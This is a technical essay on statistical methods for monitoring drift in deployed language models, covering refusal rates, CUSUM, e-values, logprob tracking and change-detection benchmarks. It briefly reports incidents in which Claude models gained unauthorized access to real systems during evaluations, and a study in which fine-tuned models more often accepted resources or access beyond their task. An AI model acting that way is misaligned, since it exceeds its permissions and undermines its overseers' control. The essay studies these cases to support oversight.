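Giving both models the same scenarios would reduce the number needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analyzing the difference between two models question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, about 60,000 scenarios would be enough.

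Monitoring often finds no cases of a behavior, and after zero cases in n independent responses, the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because the probability of seeing no cases at a true rate of p is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Zero cases in 100 responses are compatible with any rate up to about 3 percent, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 responses without a case. A team that checks 500 sessions a day would see no misuse on about 95 percent of days if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, and on about 90 percent of days if that rate doubled.

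The rule assumes that the search finds every case. If it finds only half, the limit becomes 6/n. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed a case. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found no further incidents of similar severity.

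All four known incidents came from evaluations built by one partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Transcripts that share a cause like this are not independent, so the number of separate setups probably matters more than the number of transcripts. Applying the rule of three literally would put the rate of further incidents below 1 in 160 million, but the rule assumes that the transcripts are independent.

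A team can avoid some of the sampling by estimating the probability that each query will produce the behavior, instead of waiting for it to happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behavior across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The forecasts are for a model that stays the same. A team could repeat them every month and compare, but it would first have to learn how much they vary when nothing has changed.

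### Responses that come in clusters

Ten turns of one conversation share a user and a topic, so if the model refuses in one turn it will probably refuse in others. Counting them as ten independent responses makes the noise look smaller than it is. The correction is the design effect, which multiplies the variance of the measured rate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses in each cluster, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the correlation between two responses from the same cluster. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If a day's 500 responses are 50 conversations of ten turns each, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The effective sample size is then about 135, and the smallest detectable rise over 90 days increases from 1.0 to 1.9 points.

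Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests, with and without allowing for clusters. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring the ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. Because the effect of clustering varies so much between tests, the team has to measure it.

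For production traffic, the simplest fix is to sample one turn per conversation. If the team wants to use every turn, it can calculate the variance between conversations instead of between turns. Neither method accounts for heavy users who return every day, because their effect persists across days and acts like a confounder.

Repeated runs of the same prompt count as independent draws if the team is testing whether the model has changed on a fixed set of prompts. They form a cluster if the team draws new prompts each day or wants to draw conclusions about requests in general. The intraclass correlation is then the share of the total variance that lies between prompts.

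This share was large in the coding experiment by Zhou and colleagues. The true variance for a fixed set of problems was about a quarter of the binomial figure, which implies that ρ was about 0.74. With five runs per problem, the design effect is about 4, so five runs of one problem provide only about as much evidence about coding problems in general as 1.3 single runs of different problems. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies the intraclass correlation to AI agents, whose repeated attempts at a task can also be inconsistent.

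By the same reasoning, Miller advises analysts of evaluations to average the repeated answers to each question, then calculate the standard error across those averages, clustering related questions. They should not pool all the answers as if they were independent. Repetition also has diminishing returns. In Miller's example, with difficulty spread evenly across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third compared with one answer, and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) plans precision by the number of independent sources for a similar reason.

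Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behavior being measured and can increase the differences between questions by more than it reduces the randomness within them. Lowering the temperature can also hide drift. If the probability of a refusal on some prompt rises from 0.2 to 0.4, a model at temperature zero may still comply every time, and the probe will show no change until refusal becomes the more likely reply.

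All of these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in a position paper cited in *How Many Sources*, warn against relying on the theorem in evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. For rare behaviors even thousands may be too few, because the approximation also depends on how many times the behavior occurs. If the team expects fewer than about ten cases in a period, it should use exact binomial or Poisson calculations.

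### Checking every day, and on many metrics

So far the team has run one test at the end of the period, but in practice it will look at the dashboard every morning. Testing each day's rate separately at the 5 percent level will produce about 4.5 false alarms in 90 days, with a 99 percent chance of at least one. Rerunning a test on all the data so far increases the chance of a false alarm less, because each day's result resembles the previous one. Still, for a simple test of an average, ten equally spaced checks raise that chance from 5 to about 19 percent, a hundred raise it to about 37 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the number of checks grows.

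Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms on scores from an AI grader. Every time a new score arrived, the test compared the average over a rolling window with a baseline, at the 5 percent level. It raised false alarms in 75 percent of the streams where nothing changed in one dataset, and in 67 percent in another. In the first dataset, 16 of the 60 runs where the grader changed partway through raised an alarm before the change. Such a monitor seems to detect changes quickly because it is always close to raising an alarm.

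Tracking many behaviors also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent metrics, each tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of metrics, so each test runs at 0.25 percent. The smallest detectable rise over 90 days then goes from 1.0 to about 1.4 points, a fairly modest loss of sensitivity for tracking 20 metrics instead of one.

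*evalci* offers two alternatives. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni and detects at least as many real changes. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of alarms that are false, which suits a team that can investigate several alarms and accept that a few will be false. *evalci* applies either correction to every comparison made, including those the user might not have reported.

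Merging the metrics into one average takes even fewer resources, but it can hide a local change. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, whatever the budget. Separate monitors for each topic and scoring criterion detected it with the same budgets, even after a Bonferroni correction. If refusals might rise only for medical questions, the team should therefore track those separately, even though the extra metric takes more resources.

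### The running CUSUM

The CUSUM test described earlier examines a finished series. Page's version, from 1954, is designed to run indefinitely. Xie places it in a tradition that trades the rate of false alarms against the delay in detecting a real change. Each day the team updates

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k)

where z_t is the day's deviation from the baseline, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance, usually half the shift that the team wants to catch. An alarm follows when C_t exceeds a threshold h. Small deviations never accumulate, because the allowance uses them up, and C_t cannot go below zero, so a long quiet spell doesn't delay a later alarm. A second CUSUM with the signs reversed watches for falls.

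A CUSUM that runs long enough will raise a false alarm, so the team chooses the average time until the first one instead of a significance level. The next table gives approximate values for k = 0.5 and independent noise.

| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm within 90 days | Average delay, step of 1 standard deviation | Average delay, step of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
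| 4 | 338 days | 23% | 8 days | 27 days |
| 5 | 938 days | 9% | 10 days | 38 days |
| 6 | 2,570 days | 3% | 12 days | 51 days |

Each extra unit of h makes false alarms almost three times rarer but delays detection of a large step by only about two days. With 500 responses a day, a sudden rise from 5 to 6 percent is about one standard deviation, so a CUSUM with h = 5 would detect it in about ten days. The same rise spread evenly over 90 days would take longer, perhaps two months by a rough calculation, because the allowance absorbs most of the early drift.

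These figures assume that the team knows the baseline exactly. A baseline estimated from 30 days of data has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the average time to a false alarm at h = 5 falls from 938 days to about 225.

Autocorrelation is worse. With the confounder used above (0.5 points, φ = 0.7), C_t often climbs without any change in the model. At h = 5, the average time to a false alarm falls from about two and a half years to something like three months, even if the team uses the correct day-to-day standard deviation. To get back to two and a half years, the team would have to raise h to about 9, which would increase the average delay in detecting a step of one standard deviation from 10 days to about 17.

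### E-values

An e-value measures evidence, and the team can check it as often as it likes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines it as a nonnegative quantity whose expected value, given everything observed so far, is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, explain the idea in terms of betting. A gambler starts with 1 unit of wealth and repeatedly bets against the null. If the null is true, no strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence against the null.

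For refusals, the null hypothesis could be a rate of 5 percent and the bet a rate of 6 percent. Each refusal multiplies the wealth by 0.06/0.05 = 1.2, and each non-refusal multiplies it by 0.94/0.95 = 0.989. At a true rate of 5 percent, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 1.2 + 0.95 × 0.989, which is 1. A typical day with 25 refusals in 500 responses multiplies the wealth by 0.63. The morning with 32 refusals, a rate of 6.4 percent, multiplies it by 2.4.

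If the null is true, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality, 1939). The team can therefore raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, however long it runs the monitor and however often it checks. If the true rate is 6 percent from the first day, the wealth grows by a factor of about 1.6 a day and reaches 20 in about six days.

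A change that comes later is harder to detect. After 60 days without drift, the wealth would typically be around a trillionth of its starting value and would have to recover before reaching 20. Monitors avoid this by starting new bets at later dates or by resetting the wealth, much as the CUSUM resets to zero. Some of these designs, called e-detectors, guarantee an average time to a false alarm instead of a lifetime probability of one. *What Changed?* (2026) points out that a monitor that restarts after each alarm has to divide its 5 percent false-alarm probability among the restarts. In its experiments, an e-value monitor raised no false alarms but took 20 percent longer to detect drift.

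E-values are also easy to combine. The average of several e-values is itself a valid e-value even if they depend on each other, so a team with many metrics needs no further correction, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes. Adding metrics still makes it harder to detect a change in just one of them. If only one of 20 metrics has changed and the e-values of the others have fallen to near zero, that metric's e-value must reach about 400 for the average to reach 20.

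The guarantee allows dependent data but requires the expected multiplier, given the past, to be at most 1. A persistent confounder breaks this condition. If it leads the team to expect a refusal rate of 5.5 percent today, the expected multiplier for the day's 500 responses is about 1.7, and the wealth tends to grow even though the model hasn't changed. Richter and colleagues assume in their proof that each new bet is independent of the past wealth. This is reasonable when an auditor sends fresh prompts to two models, but much less so for a single series of production traffic.

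*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) reports what happens when the condition fails. Its monitor tracked a forecasting system's errors on data such as electricity use, traffic and weather. On artificial data whose order carried no information, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On the real data it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, where the guarantee would allow about 7. Some of the real series may have drifted, but the monitor also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift when the scores came from the forecasting system. Replacing the monitor with e-detectors, including a CUSUM type, didn't help on the real data.

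One remedy is to widen the null hypothesis. Richter and colleagues' test tolerates changes too small to matter, and a team could allow for confounders in the same way by betting only that the rate is above, say, 6 percent. The guarantee would then hold under any confounder that keeps the expected rate below 6 percent, but the test would miss small drifts. Betting on the difference between the live model and a frozen control removes shared confounders without that drawback.

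Han and Qu recommend testing the whole monitor on data where nothing has changed. For a refusal series, this could mean comparing two frozen copies of the same model. By the rule of three, 60 runs without an alarm only show that the false alarm rate is below about 5 percent, and at 90 days a run, one pair of copies would need about 15 years to complete them.

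## Experiments in which the change was known

A monitor also has to raise an alarm when something has changed. Researchers test this by altering a model on their own machines, where they know what changed and when. In most of these experiments, they collect one sample of output from the original model and one from the altered model, and calculate a distance between the two. They then use a permutation test to check whether the distance is larger than chance would produce. They pool the two samples and repeatedly split the pool in two at random. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the original one.

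### Detecting a change from a single token

Logprob tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues introduced, is among the cheapest of these tests and measures token probabilities rather than behavior. The monitor sends a model the letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens (logprobs), which some APIs return with the reply. Because serving nondeterminism makes these numbers vary slightly between identical requests, the monitor averages them over ten requests. It repeats this later and uses the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages as the distance.

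To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, 290 in total. They made some by fine-tuning (further training) on 1 to 512 real conversations, some by adding random noise to the weights, and others by deleting from a thousandth of the weights to all of them. They mixed the test prompts with random user traffic so that batches varied as they might on a real server. They compared each original with itself 1,000 times and with each altered version 1,000 times.

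| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of the first token after "x" | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing (MET) | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a comparison with an altered model gives a larger distance than a comparison of the original with itself. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. At that rate, the ten requests on each side of a test take 20 hours to collect.

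The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is better established than the difference in overall accuracy. Logprob tracking had a clearer lead on small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 with a thousandth of the weights missing, compared with a sixteenth for the algebra questions and half for MET.

An AUC doesn't give the power at a given false alarm rate. If the distances with and without a change are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.915 corresponds to about 62 percent power at a 5 percent false alarm rate. A monitor that runs every hour needs a much stricter threshold, which would lower its power.

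Only 23 percent of the models that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the reply. B3IT uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

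If a small change to the model raises the score of one of two tied tokens by 0.02, that token's probability at temperature 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.505, which would take tens of thousands of tries to detect. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 0.88. The B3IT paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any small change grows without limit at a border input, where the top tokens are tied, and shrinks to zero at other prompts.

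To find border inputs, the researchers sent very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one reply. Between 105 and 1,182 of 20,000 prompts qualified, depending on the model. For each of five border inputs, a test then compares 50 stored replies with three new ones. Three is a very small sample, since when two tokens are equally likely, all three replies will use the same one a quarter of the time. Averaging over five prompts reduces this problem.

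On a version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, and 0.87 for models fine-tuned for a single step. The best other method that uses only text reached 0.61 at that price, and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year.

### Comparing samples of replies

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, tested a system called Stability Monitor. Every hour it sent 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts to a model on a local server, and turned the first token of each reply into a vector. They call the result a fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates an energy distance for each prompt and adds these up:

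energy distance = 2 × (average distance between the samples) − (average distance within the first) − (average distance within the second)

Apart from sampling noise, this statistic is zero when the two samples come from the same distribution. A permutation test compares each new fingerprint with the original baseline and gives a p-value, and e-values combine the evidence over time.

Leshin and colleagues made five kinds of change, one at a time: a different model family, a newer version, different serving software, 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights, and a temperature of 0.6 instead of 0.7. The system detected the first four at the next fingerprint. Detecting the temperature change took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. Although the temperature changed all at once rather than gradually, the result shows that repeated comparisons with a fixed baseline can detect a change that one comparison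 misses. The system raised no false alarms, but each run included only a few fingerprints before the change, so this is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate.

Other comparisons of text have been less successful. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compared how similar replies were within and between samples, after alterations that should or should not have affected the output. The AUC was 0.65 for Mistral 7B, 0.56 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.43, worse than guessing, for MagicPrompt. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the test detected between 2 and 23 percent of the real alterations, depending on the model. *You've Changed* reports that simple linguistic features of the text can distinguish five OpenAI models and Llama 3 70B from one another, but different models are much easier to tell apart than two versions of one model.

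### Tests that score a behavior

The behavioral shift audit by Richter and colleagues, the betting test described in the previous section, uses a score for a chosen behavior, which was toxicity in their main experiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. An automatic grader scored replies to prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80 percent of runs, with up to 2,000 prompts per run. More heavily altered versions needed fewer prompts. When both samples came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent over 4,000 prompts.

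To allow for changes too small to matter, the test multiplies the gambler's wealth after each prompt by

(1 + g(b) − g(b′)) / e^ε

where b and b′ are the behavior scores of the original and current models' replies, g is a function that a neural network learns from earlier prompts, and ε is the tolerance. Dividing by e^ε works like a tax on every bet. At ε = 0.0038, the bets must earn more than about 0.38 percent per prompt before the wealth grows.

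Richter and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.0038 because that was the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. In all 24 repetitions at this tolerance, the test detected all five versions they had fine-tuned on tasks unrelated to toxicity. The detection rate fell as they raised the tolerance toward each version's true distance from the original. One of the five, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less. So a team can't assume that an update for another purpose will leave safety behavior unchanged.

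In a second experiment, the tolerance was 0.0072, the effect of adding examples to a translation prompt. The test detected a switch to a much better translation model in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the size of the change, and most of the changes in these experiments were large compared with a rise in refusals from 5 to 6 percent.

**McNemar's test.** A simpler test is available when both versions answer the same questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted a method that McNemar introduced in 1947. They gave 25,282 benchmark questions to Llama 3.1 8B and to altered versions of it. The test ignores every question on which two versions agree. If b answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the statistic is

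(b − c)² / (b + c)

and it exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time when the two versions are equally accurate. Three of their comparisons give these results:

| Compared with the original | Both wrong | Right to wrong (b) | Wrong to right (c) | Both right | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 14,386 | 163 | 168 | 10,565 | 0.08 |
| 8-bit version (FP8) | 13,448 | 1,095 | 1,106 | 9,633 | 0.05 |
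| 8-bit attention cache (KV-FP8) | 13,512 | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9,487 | 17.3 |

The 8-bit attention cache lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, from 42.43 to 41.65 percent. Because both results came from the same questions, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the share of changed answers divided by the number of questions, √(0.0903/25,282), or 0.19 points. The drop is therefore 4.2 standard errors. If the results had come from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be 0.44 points and the drop only 1.8 standard errors. Kübler and colleagues' exact version of the test, which tests only for a decline, gives a p-value of 0.000017.

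A team can use the same test for refusals by replacing "right" and "wrong" with "complied" and "refused". In the earlier example of 500 probes, the model refuses each of 50 probes half the time and never refuses the other 450, so about 25 labels change between any two runs. The standard error of the difference is √(0.05/500), or 1.0 points, so comparing two single days would detect only steps of about 2.8 points or more.

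Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing questions whose answers are unlikely to change. On one benchmark of 12,032 questions, the original model got 5,604 consistently right or consistently wrong in ten runs at a temperature of 0.3. The remaining questions included 89 percent of the answers changed by the 8-bit cache. A team monitoring refusals should be careful with this advice, because a new kind of refusal would appear on prompts that the model never refuses today.

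### When the model changes and the behavior doesn't

An alarm from logprob tracking, B3IT or Stability Monitor means that the model's output distribution has changed, but refusals, sycophancy and tool misuse may not have. The FP8 version in the table above gave 2,201 answers that differed in correctness from the original's, but its accuracy was almost identical.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, a known share of which were subtly harmful. One test used 180 questions that offered the model more resources or access than its task required, and an answer counted as aligned if it declined the offer. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers relative to a model fine-tuned only on correct advice. The first row instead shows the shift in the model's internal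 activations, measured directly, as a percentage of the largest shift.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reading for power-seeking | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Aligned answers, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Aligned answers, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |

With reasoning on, behavior barely changed until 90 percent of the training data was harmful, even though the internal measurement had been rising steadily. Logprob tracking would probably have detected the fine-tuning at every proportion of harmful data. A team that only measured behavior with reasoning on would have noticed no change when 75 percent of the data was harmful, but would have seen a 30-point drop if it then switched reasoning off to save money.

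Kaplan also measured refusals of 35 harmful requests. With reasoning on, the refusal rate was 87 percent for the unmodified model, 79 percent after fine-tuning on correct advice, and 62 percent after fine-tuning on harmful advice. With so few requests, the smallest change the test could detect was about 11 to 23 points. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on these requests fell 19 points after fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone, so even harmless training data can change how often a model refuses.

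As a check on false alarms, each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered the resource questions twice. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in two combinations, the number expected by chance. But the unmodified model's results differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, so a team looking for a 1-point drift would have to keep the server instance constant or measure its effect.

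The two kinds of test work best together. Logprob tracking uses no grader and no user requests, so neither can affect its result. If the refusal rate rises while the logprobs stay the same, the grader or the request mix is the likelier cause, though a router or safety filter that acts only on sensitive requests could also raise refusals without affecting the reply to "x". If the logprobs change too, something about the deployed system has changed, and the team can run a larger set of refusal probes to find out whether it matters.

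### Steps, ramps and persistent confounders

All of these experiments compared separate versions of a model or replaced one version with another in a single step. Kaplan's doses vary in strength, but each is a separate model rather than a stage in a change over time. None of the experiments changed a model gradually over several days or added a confounder that persisted from one day to the next. Xie notes that the simplest theory of change detection assumes one distribution before the change and another after it. Xie suggests that the more relevant case for language models may be a change in how each interaction depends on past ones, and that the process may keep changing afterward.

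Three other experiments come closer to the monitoring problem:

- *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of time-series methods on scheduled drift within single conversations. A CUSUM developed on GPT-4o-mini detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A threshold rule on another measure detected 11 and 16 of them, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift.
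- In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a question-answering model's error rate rose because the researchers added harder questions from step 200 onward. The model itself stayed the same, so this was a test for a change in the request mix.
- Li tried to separate changes in the system from changes in the grader. In one set of runs, quality dropped at step 300 of 1,200, and the monitor sent only some responses for a more expensive evaluation. With 30 percent of responses evaluated this way, it missed the change in 28 percent of runs and typically took about 585 steps to detect it in the others. It raised no false alarms in 60 runs.

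The lack of persistent confounders matters because a permutation test assumes that the order of the data is irrelevant. Chauvin and colleagues made this assumption true in their experiments by reshuffling the background traffic for every sample. It would fail for a daily refusal rate if changes in the mix of requests lasted for several days. If 80 percent of the mix's deviation from its average carried over from each day to the next, and the mix accounted for all the variation in the refusal rate, a permutation test comparing two successive ten-day periods would raise false alarms about 40 percent of the time, by a rough calculation.

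The choice of baseline also matters when change is gradual. On live models, logprob tracking compares two adjacent windows of 24 hourly samples, so, like the moving baselines discussed earlier, it can miss a slow enough change. Stability Monitor keeps its original baseline until it raises an alarm, so the difference can accumulate. B3IT also keeps a baseline, but its border inputs stop being useful once the model returns the same token every time. It might detect a gradual change very early and then give no information about how far the change continued.

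### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared residual tests, trend tests and control series on a language model with a known, gradual change in behavior and a realistic mix of requests. Such an experiment would require fairly few resources.

The researchers would need two versions of an open model, the original and one that refuses more often. They could create a gradual increase in refusals by sending a growing share of requests to the stricter version. If the original refuses 5 percent of requests and the stricter version refuses 7 percent, raising that share steadily from 0 to 50 percent over 90 simulated days raises the expected refusal rate linearly from 5 to 6 percent. Kaplan's fine-tuned models would make a harder second case. With reasoning on, a steady increase in the harmful share would barely change their behavior for most of the period and then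 cause a sudden drop.

Logs of real conversations could supply the requests. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes considerable changes in user prompts over time and proposes a framework for measuring them. A year of logs contains only four separate 90-day periods, too few to estimate a false alarm rate. Researchers could sort the logged requests by topic, estimate how each topic's share changes from day to day, and simulate many request mixes in which the shares persist from one day to the next as they do in the logs.

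Researchers could draw as many simulated 90-day series as they wanted from one pool of stored replies, without generating new replies for each simulation. Fifty replies from each of the two versions to each of 5,000 requests would give a pool of 500,000. TinyChange used a similar method, drawing its comparisons from 10,000 stored outputs per prompt. With 1,000 series per condition, the standard error of a 5 percent false alarm rate would be 0.7 percentage points. Researchers could also simulate a grader update by grading the whole pool with two different graders.

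Each series would also include the original model answering the same requests, as a control. The table shows roughly how often each test should raise an alarm, based on the formulas from earlier sections, if each model gives 500 responses a day and the noise is independent.

| What changes over 90 days | Ljung-Box, 10 lags | Trend regression | Trend in live model minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
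| Nothing | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The model's refusal rate rises by 1 point | 23% | 81% | 51% |
| The request mix adds 1 point | 23% | 81% | 5% |
| The model adds 1 point and the request mix removes 1 | 5% | 5% | 51% |

Of the three series, only the control distinguishes the second row from the third. Sending each request to the control several times would recover some of the lost statistical power.

The experiment would be most informative about persistence, which the table does not account for. In the earlier calculations, even a small persistent confounder made the trend test raise false alarms more than a quarter of the time. Nobody knows whether real request mixes cause more false alarms than that or fewer. The researchers could find out by running every test on the simulated days both in order and shuffled, and comparing the false alarm rates.

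The researchers could repeat the experiment for sycophancy with another pair of models and another grader. Tool misuse would be harder to study this way. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a pool of 500,000 replies would contain only about 50 cases, so they would need a much larger pool or tasks designed to provoke misuse.

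## Observing live models from outside

Outside observers of a live model can't choose when it changes, and they rarely learn whether it did. Several groups have still measured commercial models repeatedly for weeks or months. Of these, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) came closest to the econometric approach in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, where they tested a long series for both a trend and regular cycles.

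### One physics question for 88 days

Tschisgale and Wulff gave GPT-4o the same German Physics Olympiad question about batteries and light bulbs ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. They used the same dated version of the model (gpt-4o-2024-08-06), the same prompt and a temperature of 1 throughout. The question had four options, and a response earned a quarter of a point for each one it correctly selected or left out. Despite a short interruption in October, they collected 6,930 responses, with an average score of 0.632 and a standard deviation of 0.260.

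This design excludes the two main confounders. The request never changed, and a program compared the selected options with the right answer, so no grader could drift. However, one question is weak evidence of the model's behavior in general.

They fitted a straight line and used Newey-West standard errors with enough lags to cover a week. The slope was not significant (t = −1.01). With 6,930 independent responses, the trend test formula gives a standard error of about 0.011 for the total change over the period. The test would therefore have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 0.03, a twentieth of the average score. This is fairly good evidence against a large steady drift on this question, but no evidence about a small one.

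The paper's main claim is that the score rises and falls in cycles. Fourier analysis splits a series into waves of different lengths and measures the power of each, which is roughly its contribution to the variance. To decide which waves were significant, Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the series 1,000 times and, for each frequency, took as its threshold the power that 95 percent of the shuffled series stayed below. Six frequencies exceeded their thresholds. Together, these six waves accounted for 20.3 percent of the variance between time points and moved the score by up to 0.139 from lowest to highest.

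Tschisgale and Wulff interpret this as a daily rhythm whose shape varies over the week. They suggest that providers may save computation when servers are busy, for example by sending requests to compressed versions of a model, but say their data can't establish the cause.

### Are the cycles larger than sampling noise?

The paper does not compare the variance between time points with the variance that sampling alone would produce, but its published figures are enough to make a rough comparison.

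1. **Expected from sampling.** Single responses have a variance of 0.260², or 0.0676. The average of ten independent responses should have a tenth of that, 0.00676.
2. **Observed.** The powers of the six waves add up to 0.001392. If this is 20.3 percent of the variance, the total is 0.001392/0.203 = 0.00686.
3. **Needed for the claim.** If cycles supplied 20.3 percent of the total and sampling noise the rest, the total would be 1/0.797 times the sampling noise, or about 25 percent above it.

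The observed total is only about 1 percent above the sampling noise. Tschisgale and Wulff filled the nine missing time points with the overall average, which lowers the variance slightly. Correcting for this raises the excess to about 3 percent. The standard deviation of 0.260 also includes any real variation over time, but even cycles of the claimed size would change it too little to matter here.

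The dispersion test from an earlier section gives an X² of about 712 with 692 degrees of freedom, below the alarm threshold of about 754. Cycles of the claimed size would have raised X² to around 850. Real variation over time could still make up as much as an eighth of the total without being detected, so smaller cycles remain possible.

Six waves could be significant despite almost no excess variance because the analysis tested about 88 frequencies, each at the 5 percent level, so about four should pass by chance. Six or more would pass about 28 percent of the time if the frequencies were independent. The paper's method makes neighboring frequencies slightly dependent, and two of the six are neighbors.

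The 20.3 percent is also close to what chance would give, because it mostly results from selecting the frequencies that passed the 5 percent threshold. White noise with this variance would have an average power of about 0.00012 at each frequency and a threshold of about 0.0002. Any six frequencies that only just passed would add up to about 0.0012, or 17 to 18 percent of the variance. Adding up the powers counts some of the variance more than once, because the method blurs each frequency into its neighbors.

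The periods could still be evidence if they matched a prediction made in advance. A daily cycle that varies over the week should produce peaks at 1 ± 1/7 cycles per day, or periods of 21.0 and 28.0 hours. Similar pairs should surround the 12-hour and 8-hour harmonics, which appear when a daily cycle isn't a pure sine wave. The last column of the table below gives the distance from each observed peak to the nearest predicted one, in steps of the frequency grid.

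| Observed peak | Power | Nearest prediction | Distance in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 0.000251 | 7 days | 0.1 |
| 5.5 days | 0.000210 | 7 days | 0.9 |
| 30.9 hours | 0.000224 | 28.0 hours | 1.8 |
| 21.0 hours | 0.000271 | 21.0 hours | 0 |
| 9.6 hours | 0.000229 | 8.4 hours | 7.5 |
| 8.6 hours | 0.000207 | 8.4 hours | 1.5 |

The strongest peak is exactly where the theory predicts, and the weekly peak is very close. But there is no significant peak at 24 hours, and the 9.6-hour peak is far from any prediction. The paper links the 9.6-hour peak to the 12-hour harmonic, which it says has side peaks near 10.6 and 9.2 hours. But two cycles a day plus or minus a seventh of a cycle correspond to periods of 11.2 and 12.9 hours.

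The theory would also have matched any result, given the tolerance of nearly two steps that the 30.9-hour peak needs. In its general form, the paper's formula allows a peak at every multiple of one seventh of a cycle per day, so every frequency on the grid lies within about 1.6 steps of an allowed peak.

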